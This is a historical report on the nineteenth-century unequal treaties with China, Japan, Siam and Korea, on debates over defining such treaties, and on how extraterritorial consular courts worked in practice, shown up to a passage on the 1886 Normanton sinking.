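# Unequal treaties in East Asia and how weaker states revised them

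## How China, Japan and Siam came under the treaties

The unequal treaties were agreements that Western states, and later Japan, obtained from China, Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and Korea from 1842. Under them, foreign residents answered to their own countries' courts, the host government could not change customs duties on its own, and foreign merchants could settle in named towns. Chinese nationalists popularized the phrase in the 1920s, and its meaning is still disputed. Japan, Siam and China eventually ended the main privileges, but Japan annexed Korea before it could do the same.

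Sovereignty is a state's right to make and enforce the law on its own territory without another state's permission. A consul is an official whom a state posts in a foreign town to look after its citizens and their trade; under these treaties he often acted as their judge as well. A treaty port was a town that a treaty opened to foreign trade and residence. The treaty powers were the states that held privileges under the treaties, and the host state was the state where they held them.

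Four terms recur in treaty after treaty:

- Open ports: foreigners may live and trade in certain towns.
- Foreign jurisdiction, or extraterritoriality: a foreigner answers to the courts and law of his own state.
- Fixed duties: the host state cannot alter its customs duties without foreign consent.
- Most-favoured-nation treatment: a privilege granted to any other state goes to the holder of the clause too.

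### Canton, opium and the first war

MIT Visualizing Cultures, a history project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how the Qing dynasty, China's rulers since 1644, restricted Western seaborne trade before 1842. Western merchants could trade only at the southern port of Canton (Guangzhou), and only through the Cohong, a guild of Chinese merchants with a monopoly. They could stay for only a few months of the year, in a small quarter beside their warehouses, without their families. They could not approach Qing officials directly, and their governments had no formal diplomatic relations with China through which to complain.

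Western buyers wanted Chinese goods, especially tea and silk, but had little to offer in return. By the 1750s silver made up 90 per cent of what Western nations exported to China, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Imagining China*. Opium from British India gave Western traders something else to sell. The Qing court had banned the drug, but smugglers sold it along the coast in growing quantities, and in 1839 the emperor sent a special commissioner, Lin Zexu, to Canton to stop them. Lin shut the foreign merchants in their quarter until they gave up their opium, then destroyed it. In response, Britain sent a naval expedition. By August 1842 its forces had reached Nanjing and held the Grand Canal, the waterway that carried grain to Beijing.

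China's negotiators signed the Treaty of Nanjing on a British warship on 29 August 1842. Its thirteen articles, printed in full in the USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*, opened the ports of Canton, Amoy (Xiamen), Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai to British residence and trade. China ceded Hong Kong, abolished the Cohong's monopoly and agreed to pay 21 million dollars, of which twelve million was for the war, three million for debts that Cohong merchants owed to British subjects, and six million for the opium. The treaty called the opium money a ransom for the lives of British subjects whom Chinese officials had imprisoned and threatened. British troops would stay on two islands until China had paid in full and opened the ports.

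Apart from the compensation, the Treaty of Nanjing contained nothing about the opium trade, which had started the war and went on as before, as MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The First Unequal Treaty* points out. The same essay names extraterritoriality, most-favoured-nation treatment and the fixed tariff as the core of the later system. The Nanjing treaty has no most-favoured-nation clause and does not grant extraterritoriality. Its consuls act as go-betweens and see that British merchants pay their dues, but they have no power to try anyone. The treaty commits China to setting up and publishing "a fair and regular Tariff" but specifies no rates.

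Britain filled the gaps with supplementary agreements in 1843. The next year the United States and France, which had not fought in the war, obtained treaties of their own. Caleb Cushing signed for the United States at Wangxia on 3 July 1844. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, his treaty gave the United States access to the five ports, legal rights and protections for its citizens, a tariff and most-favoured-nation status, in exchange for American help in suppressing the opium trade. The complete set of terms was therefore in place two years after the war, and Britain, the United States and France all held it.

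### Perry in Japan, Bowring in Siam

Japan's rulers followed these events closely. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled in the emperor's name, had for two centuries confined Western trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The Opium War in Japanese Eyes* (2010) describes illustrated accounts of China's defeat published in Japan in 1849, a few years before an American expedition forced the country to give up its seclusion. Officials also drew conclusions from the defeat. Fukuoka (2023), in *Re-examination of History of East Asian International Relations of the Transitional Period*, summarises the historian Hiroshi Mitani's work on the papers of a shogunal finance officer. On this evidence, the shogunate was trying in the years before 1853 to keep the country closed as far as possible, avoid a clash with the Western powers, and build adequate coastal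 defences.

Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay, in July 1853 with four warships and a letter from the president. He returned early in 1854 with a larger force, and in March Japan's shogunate signed the Convention of Kanagawa, which opened Shimoda and Hakodate to American ships. Sir John Bowring, the British governor of Hong Kong, dismissed the agreement as commercially almost worthless because it offered only two ports, limited access and no fixed customs rates.

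In 1854 the British government told Bowring to make commercial treaties with Japan, Siam and Vietnam. Tarling (1962), in *The Mission of Sir John Bowring to Siam*, quotes his instructions, which required British jurisdiction over British subjects, an authoritative English text, a right of revision after a stated time, and a share in every benefit granted to other nations. Snidvongs, in *Siam's Foreign Relations in the Reign of King Mongkut, 1851-1868*, a 1960 London doctoral thesis based on Siamese, British and French archives, explains why Bowring went to Bangkok instead of Japan. The Foreign Office cared most about Japan, but the Crimean War had broken out, the navy was watching for Russian squadrons, and Bowring judged that he could not get enough ships to succeed there. Siam therefore came into the treaty system when it did partly because Britain was short of warships, which counts against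 the idea of a British master plan.

Siam already had a treaty with British India, the Burney Treaty of 1826, but it left British subjects under Siamese law. In 1850 the court turned down a British envoy who wanted better terms. King Mongkut, who came to the throne in 1851, and his younger ministers took a different view. Bruce's *King Mongkut of Siam and His Treaty with Britain* gives their reasons: Britain had conquered Siam's old enemy Burma, the British navy had beaten China a dozen years earlier, and France was pressing on Vietnam and Cambodia to the east. When Bowring wrote that he would bring only a small escort because his mission was friendly, Siam's foreign minister replied that its size hardly mattered, since all the world knew England was a very powerful nation.

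Bowring reached the mouth of the river on 24 March 1855 with two warships and signed a treaty on 18 April. He got it quickly even though the Siamese side was divided. Much of the state's revenue came from tax farms, which were monopolies on collecting a tax, sold to the highest bidder, and powerful nobles lived off them. The Kalahom, the leading minister, told Bowring that these taxes were ruining the country and that no minister dared attack them alone. His uncle, the Second Regent, supervised the farms and led the resistance.

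At one point the king's commissioners went back on what they had already accepted, and the Kalahom sent word that he could not change their minds. Bowring replied that he would leave his steamer *Rattler* anchored off the city, despite a promise to move it for a religious procession. He would treat his visit as a mere courtesy call and come back only after consulting the British admiral and his French and American colleagues. The threat ended the commissioners' opposition. Tarling reports from the British journals that the Kalahom then told the British privately that Bowring's "forcible language" had given him much satisfaction, though he had to hide this from the other commissioners.

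KMUTT Library's *The King Mongkut Studies Initiative*, from a Thai university named after the king, presents the talks as a deliberate strategy by Siam. It plausibly argues that Siam got better terms on some points and so escaped what had happened to China and Burma, but its claim that Siam granted without resistance whatever Britain would clearly not drop is implausible given the archival record. Snidvongs found that British jurisdiction and the English text met very strong objections. The Siamese commissioners feared that if Britain had a consul, every other nation would demand one, so they asked for a delay until thirty British ships had called at Bangkok. The two sides settled on ten, and the British envoys already knew that about fifteen ships came in an average year. Mongkut himself objected to the clause on the English text, and the negotiators moved it from the treaty to the attached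 trade regulations, where it had the same effect.

Siam seems to have been most calculating in its choice of partner. The Kalahom said he was glad Bowring had come before the Americans and the French, because a treaty with Britain could serve as a sufficient pattern for whatever the others might demand. The commissioners said they did not fear a British consul on political grounds, since Britain already had almost more territory in the East than it could control, but they would not say the same of other nations. After the signing, the king's half-brother asked for British protection if France or America later made unreasonable demands. Mongkut may also have had something to gain at home. Fukuoka reports Junko Koizumi's finding that the king used the treaty to take control of the China trade from rival princes, nobles and merchants.

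The Bowring Treaty put British subjects under their consul, replaced the old charges on ships with fixed import and export duties, abolished nearly all the trading monopolies and included most-favoured-nation treatment. Either party could ask for revision after ten years. By 1868, the United States and almost every European state had treaties on the same pattern.

### The second war and Japan's commercial treaties

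Townsend Harris, an American merchant turned diplomat, was the first to copy the Bowring Treaty. He signed his version in Bangkok in 1856, on his way to take up the post of consul general in Japan. Harry Parkes, Bowring's chief negotiator in Siam, had meanwhile become consul at Canton. In October 1856, Chinese officials there boarded the *Arrow*, a ship flying the British flag, and arrested its crew. Parkes demanded redress and Bowring backed him, though Snidvongs writes that the two men had been "on their best behaviour" in Bangkok the year before. The quarrel grew into the Second Opium War, in which France fought on Britain's side.

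In June 1858, with Anglo-French forces at Tianjin, the port nearest Beijing, Qing negotiators signed treaties with Russia, the United States, Britain and France within two weeks. The treaties opened more ports, let foreign ships use the Yangtze River and allowed permanent foreign diplomats in Beijing. Foreigners could now travel inland with passports, and missionaries could preach there. A tariff agreement later that year legalized opium imports by putting a duty on them. The Qing court then resisted the arrangements for ratification, and the fighting resumed. In October 1860 British and French troops looted the Summer Palace outside Beijing and entered the city, and British troops then burned the palace. The Convention of Beijing confirmed the treaties, opened Tianjin to trade, raised the indemnity China owed and gave Britain the Kowloon peninsula opposite Hong Kong.

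By July 1858 Harris had a draft commercial treaty ready, but the shogunate was holding back because the emperor in Kyoto would not approve it. When news of the Tianjin treaties reached Japan that month, Harris warned that British and French fleets would soon arrive with harsher demands, and that it would be better to sign with him first. The shogunate signed on 29 July. By early October, Dutch, Russian, British and French envoys had treaties modelled on Harris's text. The British, French and Russian signatories had come almost straight from Tianjin, where Lord Elgin signed for Britain on 26 June before signing at Edo on 26 August.

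Japan's treaties of 1858 added foreign jurisdiction and duties fixed by agreement, which Perry's had lacked. Yokohama, Nagasaki and Hakodate opened to trade in 1859, and other ports and cities were to follow. The emperor still had not consented, and he objected especially to opening Osaka and Hyogo (now Kobe), so in 1862 the shogunate had to get Britain's agreement to a five-year delay. Samurai hostile to the treaties attacked and killed foreigners, and the shogunate fell in 1868.

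### Defeat, warships and calculation

China signed its treaties because it had lost wars and had foreign troops on its soil. Japan's shogunate signed in 1854 with Perry's squadron offshore, and again in 1858 because a Chinese defeat made the warning of more squadrons credible. In Siam the only force in sight was one steamer in the river, and the ministers who wanted a treaty were working out which foreign power was safest to yield to.

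The three states came under different pressures, but the results were more alike. By 1860 all three had lost the power to try most Westerners in their own courts and to set their own customs duties. China, defeated in war, also gave up land and paid indemnities, which neither Japan nor Siam did in its first treaties. The terms on opium differed too. Harris's treaty banned its import into Japan. Siam admitted it free of duty, but importers could sell only to the government's licensed dealer. China had gone to war over the drug and ended up with a legal trade in it. Signing early probably explains some of the better terms, but Harris, unlike the British in China, also had no Indian opium revenue to protect.

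Chinese pupils learn a blunter lesson, which Asia Pacific Curriculum's *Opium Wars* (2019) gives as the saying "if you are backward, you will take a beating". Siam does not fit the saying well. It was hardly stronger than China in 1855, yet it gave up some of its courts' jurisdiction and control of its tariff without being defeated in a war.

Korea came last, in 1876, and the power that opened it was Japan.

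| Host state | First treaty of this kind | Foreign jurisdiction ended | Fixed duties ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Nanjing, with Britain, 1842 | 1943 (Britain and the United States) | 1929–30 |
| Japan | Kanagawa, with the United States, 1854; courts and duties from 1858 | 1899 | 1911 |
| Siam | Bowring Treaty, with Britain, 1855 | In stages, 1909 to the late 1930s | 1926–27 |
| Korea | Ganghwa, with Japan, 1876 | No recovery; Japan annexed Korea in 1910 | No recovery |

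## What makes a treaty unequal

Critics have called these treaties unequal for four reasons: the host state signed under threat, it took on nearly all the obligations, it gave up powers that a state normally keeps, and the treaty had no end date. In *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?*, Craven (2005) treats the first three as separate charges and notes that a treaty need not meet them all. Terms imposed by a victor may be tolerable, and a state may freely accept lopsided ones. He mentions the missing time limit only as a common feature of the treaties.

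### Coercion

The Treaty of Nanjing is easy to classify as unequal because China signed it with Britain just after losing a war to it. Japan's 1858 commercial treaty with the United States is harder to classify because Townsend Harris, the American negotiator, warned of British and French fleets, not American ones.

A state could offer a treaty out of fear even when nobody meant to threaten it. Craven notes that in 1854 Japanese officials offered one to a British admiral, James Stirling, because they thought his squadron had come to Nagasaki to demand a treaty. He had apparently come to ask Japan to stay neutral in Britain's war with Russia.

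China's treaties show how hard it is to define an unequal treaty by coercion. The United States signed one in 1844 and Sweden-Norway in 1847, though neither had fought China. George Keeton, a British lawyer, argued in 1929 that most foreign powers had obtained their Chinese treaties freely, with Britain, France and Japan as the exceptions. His claim is defensible if coercion means only a threat by the other signatory. If it also includes China's fear of another state's navy, few of the treaties were obtained freely.

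European states also regularly coerced one another into treaties. Lawyers upheld the settlements of 1815, after Napoleon's defeat, and 1856, after Russia's. The American jurist Henry Wheaton gave the standard reason in a textbook that Chinese officials read in translation from 1864. He wrote that violence makes a private contract void, but that a defeated nation's treaty must bind it because wars could otherwise end only in "the utter subjugation and ruin of the weaker party". In 1921 the US State Department's solicitor applied the same reasoning to Germany's signature of the Treaty of Versailles. He wrote that a defeated nation has in effect no choice, but that the law treats its signature as voluntary.

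Many Germans denounced the Treaty of Versailles as a dictated peace, but historians seldom call it or earlier European settlements unequal treaties. Part of the reason is probably that a defeated European state might lose land and money but usually kept the right to try the victors' merchants in its own courts.

### One-sided obligations

According to Craven, China's 1844 treaty with the United States and its treaty with Sweden-Norway were entirely one-sided. Other treaties included minor terms that applied to both sides, such as the right to send consuls. None of the Western treaties with China, Japan or Siam allowed the Asian state's consuls to try its own subjects abroad.

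China and Japan made a different arrangement with each other at Tianjin on 13 September 1871. Li Hongzhang signed for China and Date Munenari for Japan, with no war behind them. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Tientsin, 1871*, each country could post consuls in the other's open ports, and the courts worked as follows:

- If two Japanese merchants in a Chinese port quarrelled over money, the Japanese consul decided the case by Japanese law. A Chinese consul did the same for two Chinese merchants in Japan.
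- If the quarrel was between a Chinese and a Japanese, the consul first tried to settle it. If he failed, he and the local authority heard the case together.
- If a foreign resident joined a gang of robbers, the consul and the local authority tried him jointly at a port. In the interior the local authority tried him alone.

Even the copies of the treaty were balanced, since each side's version named its own country first. However, one clause favored China by requiring Japan to write to it in Chinese or attach a Chinese version, while China could write in Chinese alone.

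Under their 1871 treaty, China and Japan each gave up much the same jurisdiction over foreigners that Japan had lost to the Western states in 1858, but each got the same concession in return. The treaty does not usually appear on lists of unequal treaties, which suggests that foreign jurisdiction was objectionable mainly when only one side had it. After Japan defeated China in 1895, the two countries replaced the treaty, and from 1896 only Japan kept consular courts in the other's territory. The new arrangement does belong on the lists, but it was one-sided and also followed a war, so comparing it with the old treaty cannot show which of the two matters more.

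One-sidedness is also too broad to define an unequal treaty by itself. In the late 1960s the People's Republic of China drew up a list of unequal treaties that included the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The second does bind its members unequally, because five states may keep nuclear weapons and the rest promise not to acquire them. Other treaties involve no exchange at all. A state that promises not to commit genocide gets no particular benefit from the other signatories in return, and the International Court of Justice held in 1951 that one cannot look for a contractual balance in such a treaty.

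### Lost powers and missing end dates

Every treaty restricts what a state may do. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, ruled in 1923 that making such commitments was an exercise of sovereignty. Craven observes that the treaty powers could therefore answer East Asian complaints by saying that the host states had exercised their sovereignty when they agreed to give it up.

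Calling a treaty unequal requires naming the particular powers it took from the state. Chinese diplomats did this early on. Wang's *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties* quotes Zeng Jize, China's minister in London from 1878, who saw that Western countries exempted diplomats from local courts but not ordinary foreigners. Western textbooks supported him. Wheaton's *Elements of International Law* gave each state exclusive jurisdiction within its territory, and extraterritoriality took that jurisdiction away.

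The lack of an end date is a weaker test, although it mattered a great deal in practice. Article XIII of the *Treaty between the United States and Japan*, Harris's treaty of 1858, allowed either government to seek changes after 4 July 1872, and the Bowring Treaty had a similar clause for Siam. But these clauses only set a date for talks, and the old terms stayed in force unless the treaty power agreed to new ones.

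An indefinite term made a bad treaty worse, but it did not make a treaty unequal. Many unobjectionable treaties also had no end date. China and Japan pledged in 1871 to observe theirs "in perpetuity", and peace treaties do not normally expire. A treaty could also have a time limit and still be unequal in the view of China's Nationalist government, which announced in 1928 that it was cancelling those unequal treaties that had "already expired".

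### How the phrase spread

Chinese officials complained of unequal treatment long before they used the term "unequal treaty." In 1839 Lin Zexu, the commissioner who destroyed the opium at Canton, wrote to Queen Victoria that foreigners trading in England had to obey English law, and that foreigners in China should all the more obey Chinese law. Later in the century the reformer Zheng Guanying concluded that international law could govern relations between equally powerful states but would not necessarily work between unequal ones.

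The Chinese term for "unequal treaties" is *bupingdeng tiaoyue*. Sun Yat-sen, who founded the Nationalist party (the Guomindang), made it a slogan by calling for China to abrogate, or cancel outright, the unequal treaties. The Nationalists and the Communists both took up the call to win public support, according to the Chinese history *被“废除不平等条约”遮蔽的北洋修约史(1912~1928)(修订本)* (roughly, "the Beiyang history of treaty revision hidden by 'abolish the unequal treaties'"). The title refers to the governments in Beijing that were renegotiating treaties while the slogan took hold elsewhere. Wang's earlier article, *The Discourse of Unequal Treaties in Modern China* (2003), studies the phrase as a political symbol that the two parties shared during their uneasy alliance of 1924–27.

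Books on the subject sold well. Wang counts more than a dozen with the phrase in their titles, and finds that a 1925 work on imperialism in China by the Nationalist politician Wang Jingwei had been reprinted eleven times by 1930.

Writers in the mid-1920s disagreed about what defined the unequal treaties. In 1925, Jin Baokang divided them into those China should end by agreement and those it should end without it. In 1926, Qiu Zuming singled out four agreements as the most damaging: the treaties of Nanjing and Tianjin, the Boxer Protocol of 1901 and Japan's Twenty-One Demands of 1915. That same year, Zhang Tinghao used Lenin's terms to explain the treaties as a whole as a product of capitalism in the imperialist countries.

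Tseng Yu-hao, a senior Chinese judge, conceded in a 1931 legal study that the concept of an unequal treaty was vague. His definition covered agreements made "in the Orient with Christian powers" at a time when nobody seriously defended territorial sovereignty. It fits the treaties of the 1840s and 1850s well enough, but it leaves out the treaties Japan later imposed on China and Korea, since Japan was not a Christian power.

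No agreed list has emerged since. *China in the age of unequal treaties* refers to more than five hundred such treaties up to the 1900s, while lists in reference works contain a few dozen. These totals are too far apart to be counts of the same thing.

Defenders of the treaties also appealed to equality. The British government told China in 1929 that relations between equal states had once been "entirely alien to Chinese modes of thought". H. G. W. Woodhead, a British journalist who opposed giving up extraterritoriality, wrote that year that the Opium War had really been fought to make China treat Western nations as equals. This claim had some basis, because the Qing court had expected foreign envoys to acknowledge the emperor's superiority. But wanting equal treatment for envoys does not explain why Britain also needed control over China's tariff.

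### The objection that every treaty is unequal

Some international lawyers think the category of unequal treaties makes no sense. Craven sets out their case, drawing on articles by Ingrid Detter (1966) and Lucius Caflisch (1992). Two states almost never bargain with equal power or take on equal burdens, so calling some treaties unequal either describes nearly all of them or assumes what it needs to prove. Caflisch adds that nobody can reliably value a state's obligations, and a state that does badly in one treaty may have done well in another.

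A court would also have to decide which kinds of power count and how large a gap in power cancels a treaty. A strict requirement of balance could even hurt weak states by ruling out treaties that deliberately favour them. The fiction of equality also has some value, because once both sides have ratified a treaty, the stronger is as bound as the weaker and cannot use its strength as an excuse.

Craven replies that the fiction that every treaty is a bargain between equals makes a concession extracted with warships look like an ordinary exchange. He also argues that the objection undermines itself. Lawyers say treaties bind because states consent to them, but this is persuasive only if most treaties serve both parties reasonably well. Someone who insists that nobody can tell a fair treaty from an imposed one cannot show that they do.

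Craven also finds an inconsistency in the lawyers' arguments. Some say that inequality is everywhere and has no legal remedy, while others say that the modern ban on force has already remedied it. Defenders of the present law sometimes use both arguments.

The objection is sound as advice to judges, because a rule that voided "unequal" treaties without defining them would put a great many agreements in doubt. Craven does not propose such a rule, and he says expressly that he is not trying to revive the doctrine. The objection is much weaker as an argument against using the term in history. Historians can easily establish that British consuls tried British subjects in Bangkok while no Siamese consul tried anyone in London, without comparing the value of the two countries' obligations.

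### What the Vienna Convention forbids

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, deals with coercion in two articles. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening or harming the state's representative. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force against another in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

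Article 52 reverses Wheaton's rule for wars of conquest, but it covers only unlawful force. A state that fights in self-defence, or with the Security Council's authority, does not automatically lose the treaty it obtains. The article also omits economic pressure. The conference condemned military, political and economic coercion in a separate declaration attached to its Final Act, outside the Convention. Ian Sinclair, a British lawyer, defended the omission, arguing that an economic test would endanger any treaty between a rich country and a poor one. He was probably right, which suggests that economic pressure is common in such treaties.

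The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not invalidate the nineteenth-century treaties, because it applies only to treaties made after it came into force in 1980. When Britain fought China in 1839–42, international law did not forbid a state to go to war for better terms.

Many of the unequal treaties might have been valid even if Article 52 had existed at the time. Craven thinks that the Treaty of Nanjing might have been void under it, but that the treaties with Japan and Siam would not clearly have been, because the threat behind them was mostly implied. In a 1973 case between Britain and Iceland over fishing limits, the International Court of Justice required clear evidence of coercion, beyond the presence of warships off the coast. Under that standard, Bowring's steamer in the river at Bangkok would have been hard to use as proof of coercion.

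Coercion is also the only one of the old complaints that the Convention addresses. The Convention does not require each side to give something in exchange, and it does not void a treaty for taking away a state's jurisdiction. Its separate rule on changed circumstances does not help a state whose terms were unequal from the start.

### A working definition

In this report, an unequal treaty is one that a state obtained under pressure and that limited the other side's sovereign powers without a matching limit on its own. Pressure includes implied threats and fear of a third country's forces, so Harris's treaty with Japan and Bowring's with Siam both qualify. The definition excludes the Sino-Japanese treaty of 1871. A treaty can be unequal whether or not it had an end date.

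The definition also covers the Treaty of Versailles on one point, because Versailles capped Germany's army without a matching cap on the victors' armies. Requiring that the stronger side judged the weaker side's laws uncivilised would exclude Versailles, but it would also make the treaty powers' own justification part of the definition. It seems better to accept that the definition includes Versailles.

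## Extraterritoriality and the consular courts

Extraterritoriality was an exception to the ordinary rule that a state's courts judge everyone within its borders, whatever their nationality. Kayaoglu calls this rule territoriality in *Legal Imperialism*. Under extraterritoriality, a British merchant in Shanghai who broke a contract, or a British sailor in Yokohama who stabbed a porter, went before a British court.

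The Chinese minister Zeng Jize had contrasted extraterritoriality with diplomatic immunity, which states grant to one another and which protects only a small number of officials. Extraterritoriality covered every trader, missionary and runaway sailor who was a national of a treaty power.

Consular courts also differed from colonial courts. In Hong Kong, which China had ceded, British judges could try Chinese residents as well as British ones, but their authority ended at the border. *Unequal treaty in practice* (2024) examines the trouble this caused when Chinese debtors fled from Hong Kong into China. The British court in Shanghai could try British subjects but had no power over Chinese residents. In an 1896 hearing printed in the China Overland Trade Report, a barrister told a Hong Kong judge that the British "do not possess an inch of territory there" and rented even the consulate's grounds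 from the Chinese government.

Some Asian officials saw little wrong with extraterritoriality at first. Qing emperors had earlier let some foreign communities settle their own disputes. *The British Courts and Extra-territoriality in Japan, 1859-1899*, Cortazzi's review of Christopher Roberts's history of those courts, notes that the shogunate readily accepted the terms of 1858.

### How a dispute went to court

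Suppose that in the 1880s a Japanese dealer in Yokohama delivered silk to a British merchant, who refused to pay. The defendant's nationality determined which court heard a case, so the dealer had to sue in the British court. He would have had to sue an American before the American consul and a German before the German consul. If the merchant wanted to sue the dealer, he had to use a Japanese court. The same rule applied to crimes, so Japanese police who caught a British burglar had to hand him over to his consul.

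Kayaoglu counts forty-four Western consular courts in Japan's treaty ports in the mid-1880s, about six of them British. Around 1926 China had twenty-six British courts, eighteen American and eighteen French. A Chinese creditor who had lent money to a Briton and a Frenchman in the same business had to bring two lawsuits, under two countries' laws, to recover the money.

The silk dealer also had to accept the British court's authority over him. A British order of 1886 for China, Japan and Korea, reprinted in the *Directory and Chronicle* for 1896, required a foreigner who wanted to use a British court to first file his consent to its jurisdiction. The court could also demand a certificate that his own government did not object.

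The judge was usually the consul alone, an official of the executive branch rather than the judiciary. Earnshaw Books' history of the courts, *Gunboat Justice Volume 1*, adds that consular officers usually had no legal training. A consul's other work was to help the same merchants who came before him as defendants. Cobbing's *A Victorian Embarrassment* quotes an 1860 warning from the British government's own lawyers that consuls in countries such as China, Siam and Japan often had wider powers than any court or magistrate in Britain.

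Foreign residents tended to assume that they did not have to obey local law. The Japanese government answered that it had given up the power to try foreigners but kept the power to make laws for them (Howland 2018, *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia*). A foreigner who wanted to hunt therefore needed a Japanese licence, although only his own consul could punish him for hunting without one.

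The outcome of a case then depended on the consul. A consular court acquitted John Middleton, an American who had shot a Japanese policeman trying to arrest him for illegal hunting. By 1879, after several such scandals, the foreign governments had told their nationals in Japan that they must obey Japanese law. In China it remained less clear whether foreigners had to obey local law.

If a Japanese seller sued a British merchant in a British consular court over a silk sale, the merchant could not counterclaim there for rotten silk. He had to bring a separate case in a Japanese court. A lawsuit over a collision at sea finally settled this rule. In November 1892 the *Ravenna*, a steamer of the British company P&O, collided with the Japanese navy's *Chishima*, and seventy-four Japanese sailors drowned. Japan's government sued P&O in the British court at Yokohama for 850,000 yen, and the company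 counterclaimed for the damage to its ship.

The Yokohama judge rejected the counterclaim, but the British appeal court in Shanghai allowed it. In July 1895 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, overturned the Shanghai decision and rejected the counterclaim. According to the barrister's summary in the China Overland Trade Report, the Privy Council held that Britain had only the jurisdiction in Japan that the treaty conceded, and that a counterclaim counted as a separate suit against the Japanese side.

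The historian Richard Chang notes in *The Chishima Case* (1975) that the Privy Council also hinted at a way around its own rule. In an earlier case, an English court had withheld part of a foreign shipowner's damages until he agreed to pay his share of the other ship's losses. P&O settled for £10,000, roughly a tenth of what Japan had claimed, after more than two years in three courts. No judge in the lawsuit had decided which ship was to blame.

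The rule could hurt British owners too. In April 1896 a Norwegian steamer and a British one collided in the river at Shanghai. The Norwegians sued in the British court there and lost, but the court would not assess the damages the British owners sought in return. The British owners then brought a new case in Hong Kong, because a colony's court could hear cases against defendants who were not British.

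### British and American judges

Appeals from British consular courts in China, Japan and Korea went to the Supreme Court in Shanghai, and from there to the Privy Council. Until 1865, appeals and cases that carried the death penalty had gone to Hong Kong.

The case of Michael Moss, a young British trader, showed how badly the consular courts worked. In November 1860 he shot and seriously wounded a Japanese guard who was arresting him for breaking the ban on hunting near Edo Castle. The consular court fined him and ordered him out of the country. Rutherford Alcock, the British minister in Japan, added three months in prison, which the Hong Kong court overturned. British merchants in Yokohama meanwhile collected money for the fine. Alcock asked for trained judges to replace what he called "boy consuls".

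In 1865 Britain set up its Supreme Court for China and Japan in Shanghai, with a judge who could travel to the other ports. Cobbing traces this reform to a case in which a British merchant in Yokohama faced a murder charge. The Japanese witnesses could not go to Hong Kong because Japanese law still forbade them to travel abroad. Britain added a Court for Japan in 1879. An order printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, required the heads of both courts to be barristers of at least seven years' standing.

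Even with trained judges, the system was still expensive and distant. If a silk dealer won a case against a foreign merchant in Yokohama, the merchant might appeal to Shanghai, and the dealer would have to pay for lawyers in another country or drop his claim.

The United States relied on its consuls until 1906, when Congress created the United States Court for China. The court was based in Shanghai, had jurisdiction over all American citizens in the "District of China", and lasted until 1943 (Ruskola 2008, *Colonialism without Colonies*). Congress was worried about badly behaved Americans harming their country's interests, according to a USC review of a book on the court by the historian Eileen Scully. The court had no code of its own, so it borrowed law from the District of Columbia and from American territories. Appeals went to a federal court in California.

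One of its early defendants was Henry Demenil, an American who had killed a Tibetan Buddhist lama while passing through a village in Yunnan, in China's far southwest. The court's district attorney prosecuted him in Shanghai in December 1907. The judge drew on Demenil's diary, which described the killing as unintentional, and acquitted him. Kayaoglu reports that the judge attributed the killing to Demenil's "nervous condition", his physical weakness, the loneliness of the place and "the rarefied mountain air". A consular court could seldom have provided a professional prosecutor, as this court did. But the trial took place more than a thousand miles from the killing, and the judge relied on Demenil's own account of it.

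### Shanghai's settlements and the Mixed Court

Under the treaties, Chinese people remained subject to Chinese courts. In Shanghai, foreign authority gradually came to reach them as well.

The foreign settlements in the treaty ports stood on land held under leases in perpetuity. Howland explains that these leases transferred some powers of jurisdiction but not sovereignty, so the land remained Chinese. In Shanghai's International Settlement, foreign ratepayers elected a Municipal Council that collected taxes and ran its own police force, though most of the residents were Chinese. Such leases could outlast the consular courts. After Japan recovered jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899, it tried to tax the buildings on leased land in its former settlements. Britain, France and Germany objected, and an international tribunal ruled against Japan in 1905.

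The Shanghai Mixed Court grew out of experiments by Harry Parkes, the British consul whose demands over the *Arrow* had led to the Second Opium War. During that war, he had a Chinese magistrate attend the court in occupied Canton. A report to the emperor complained that the magistrate sat below the English and French judges and was not allowed to talk, spit or smoke. In 1864 Parkes worked with Chinese officials in Shanghai to create a court for Chinese defendants and foreigners who had no consul. A Chinese magistrate presided, and a foreign official called an assessor sat beside him.

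The assessors passed judgment on Chinese defendants, although new regulations in 1869 and a Sino-British agreement in 1876 were meant to stop this. The court closed for a time in 1885 after a Chinese official assaulted the British assessor. It also began to try cases in which both sides were Chinese, which Howland regards as a plain usurpation of China's courts. After the revolution of 1911, the foreign consuls took over appointing the Chinese judges. In 1926 they agreed to hand the court back, and a Chinese Provisional Court replaced it.

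### The gambling raid of 1929

In 1929 the settlement's police raided gambling dens in Shanghai and arrested about 300 people, both Chinese and foreign. Wang quotes the *China Weekly Review*, an English-language magazine published in the city, which listed what happened to them.

| Nationality | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chinese (about 160 people) | Sentences from fines of $200–450 to 50 days in jail |
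| Russian (two) | 50 days in jail and a $200 fine |
| Portuguese (one) | $50 fine |
| British | An order to stay away from gambling houses |
| Spanish | A caution, then release |
| Japanese (one) | Case put off to a later hearing |

Each court applied its own country's law. The Spanish consul could only caution the Spaniards because Spanish law apparently allowed this kind of gambling. The British court could convict only under a statute from the reign of Henry VIII, who died in 1547.

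The two Russians on the list went before the same Chinese court as the Chinese defendants, because the Soviet Union had given up its privileges in 1924, and they received sentences of similar severity. This suggests that the foreigners who were treated leniently benefited from the court that tried them, not from a general leniency toward Europeans in Shanghai. However, the list does not distinguish people who ran the games from those who only played, which may account for some of the differences.

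### The *Normanton* and the fairness of the courts in Japan

The British freighter *Normanton* hit a rock in a storm off the Japanese coast on 24 October 1886 and sank. Its British officers and crew escaped in lifeboats, and all twenty-five Japanese passengers drowned. The British court at Hyogo (Kobe) held an inquiry and cleared the crew of misconduct, which caused outrage in Japan. Kayaoglu contrasts this result with similar cases involving European passengers, in which courts often convicted the crew of murder or manslaughter.

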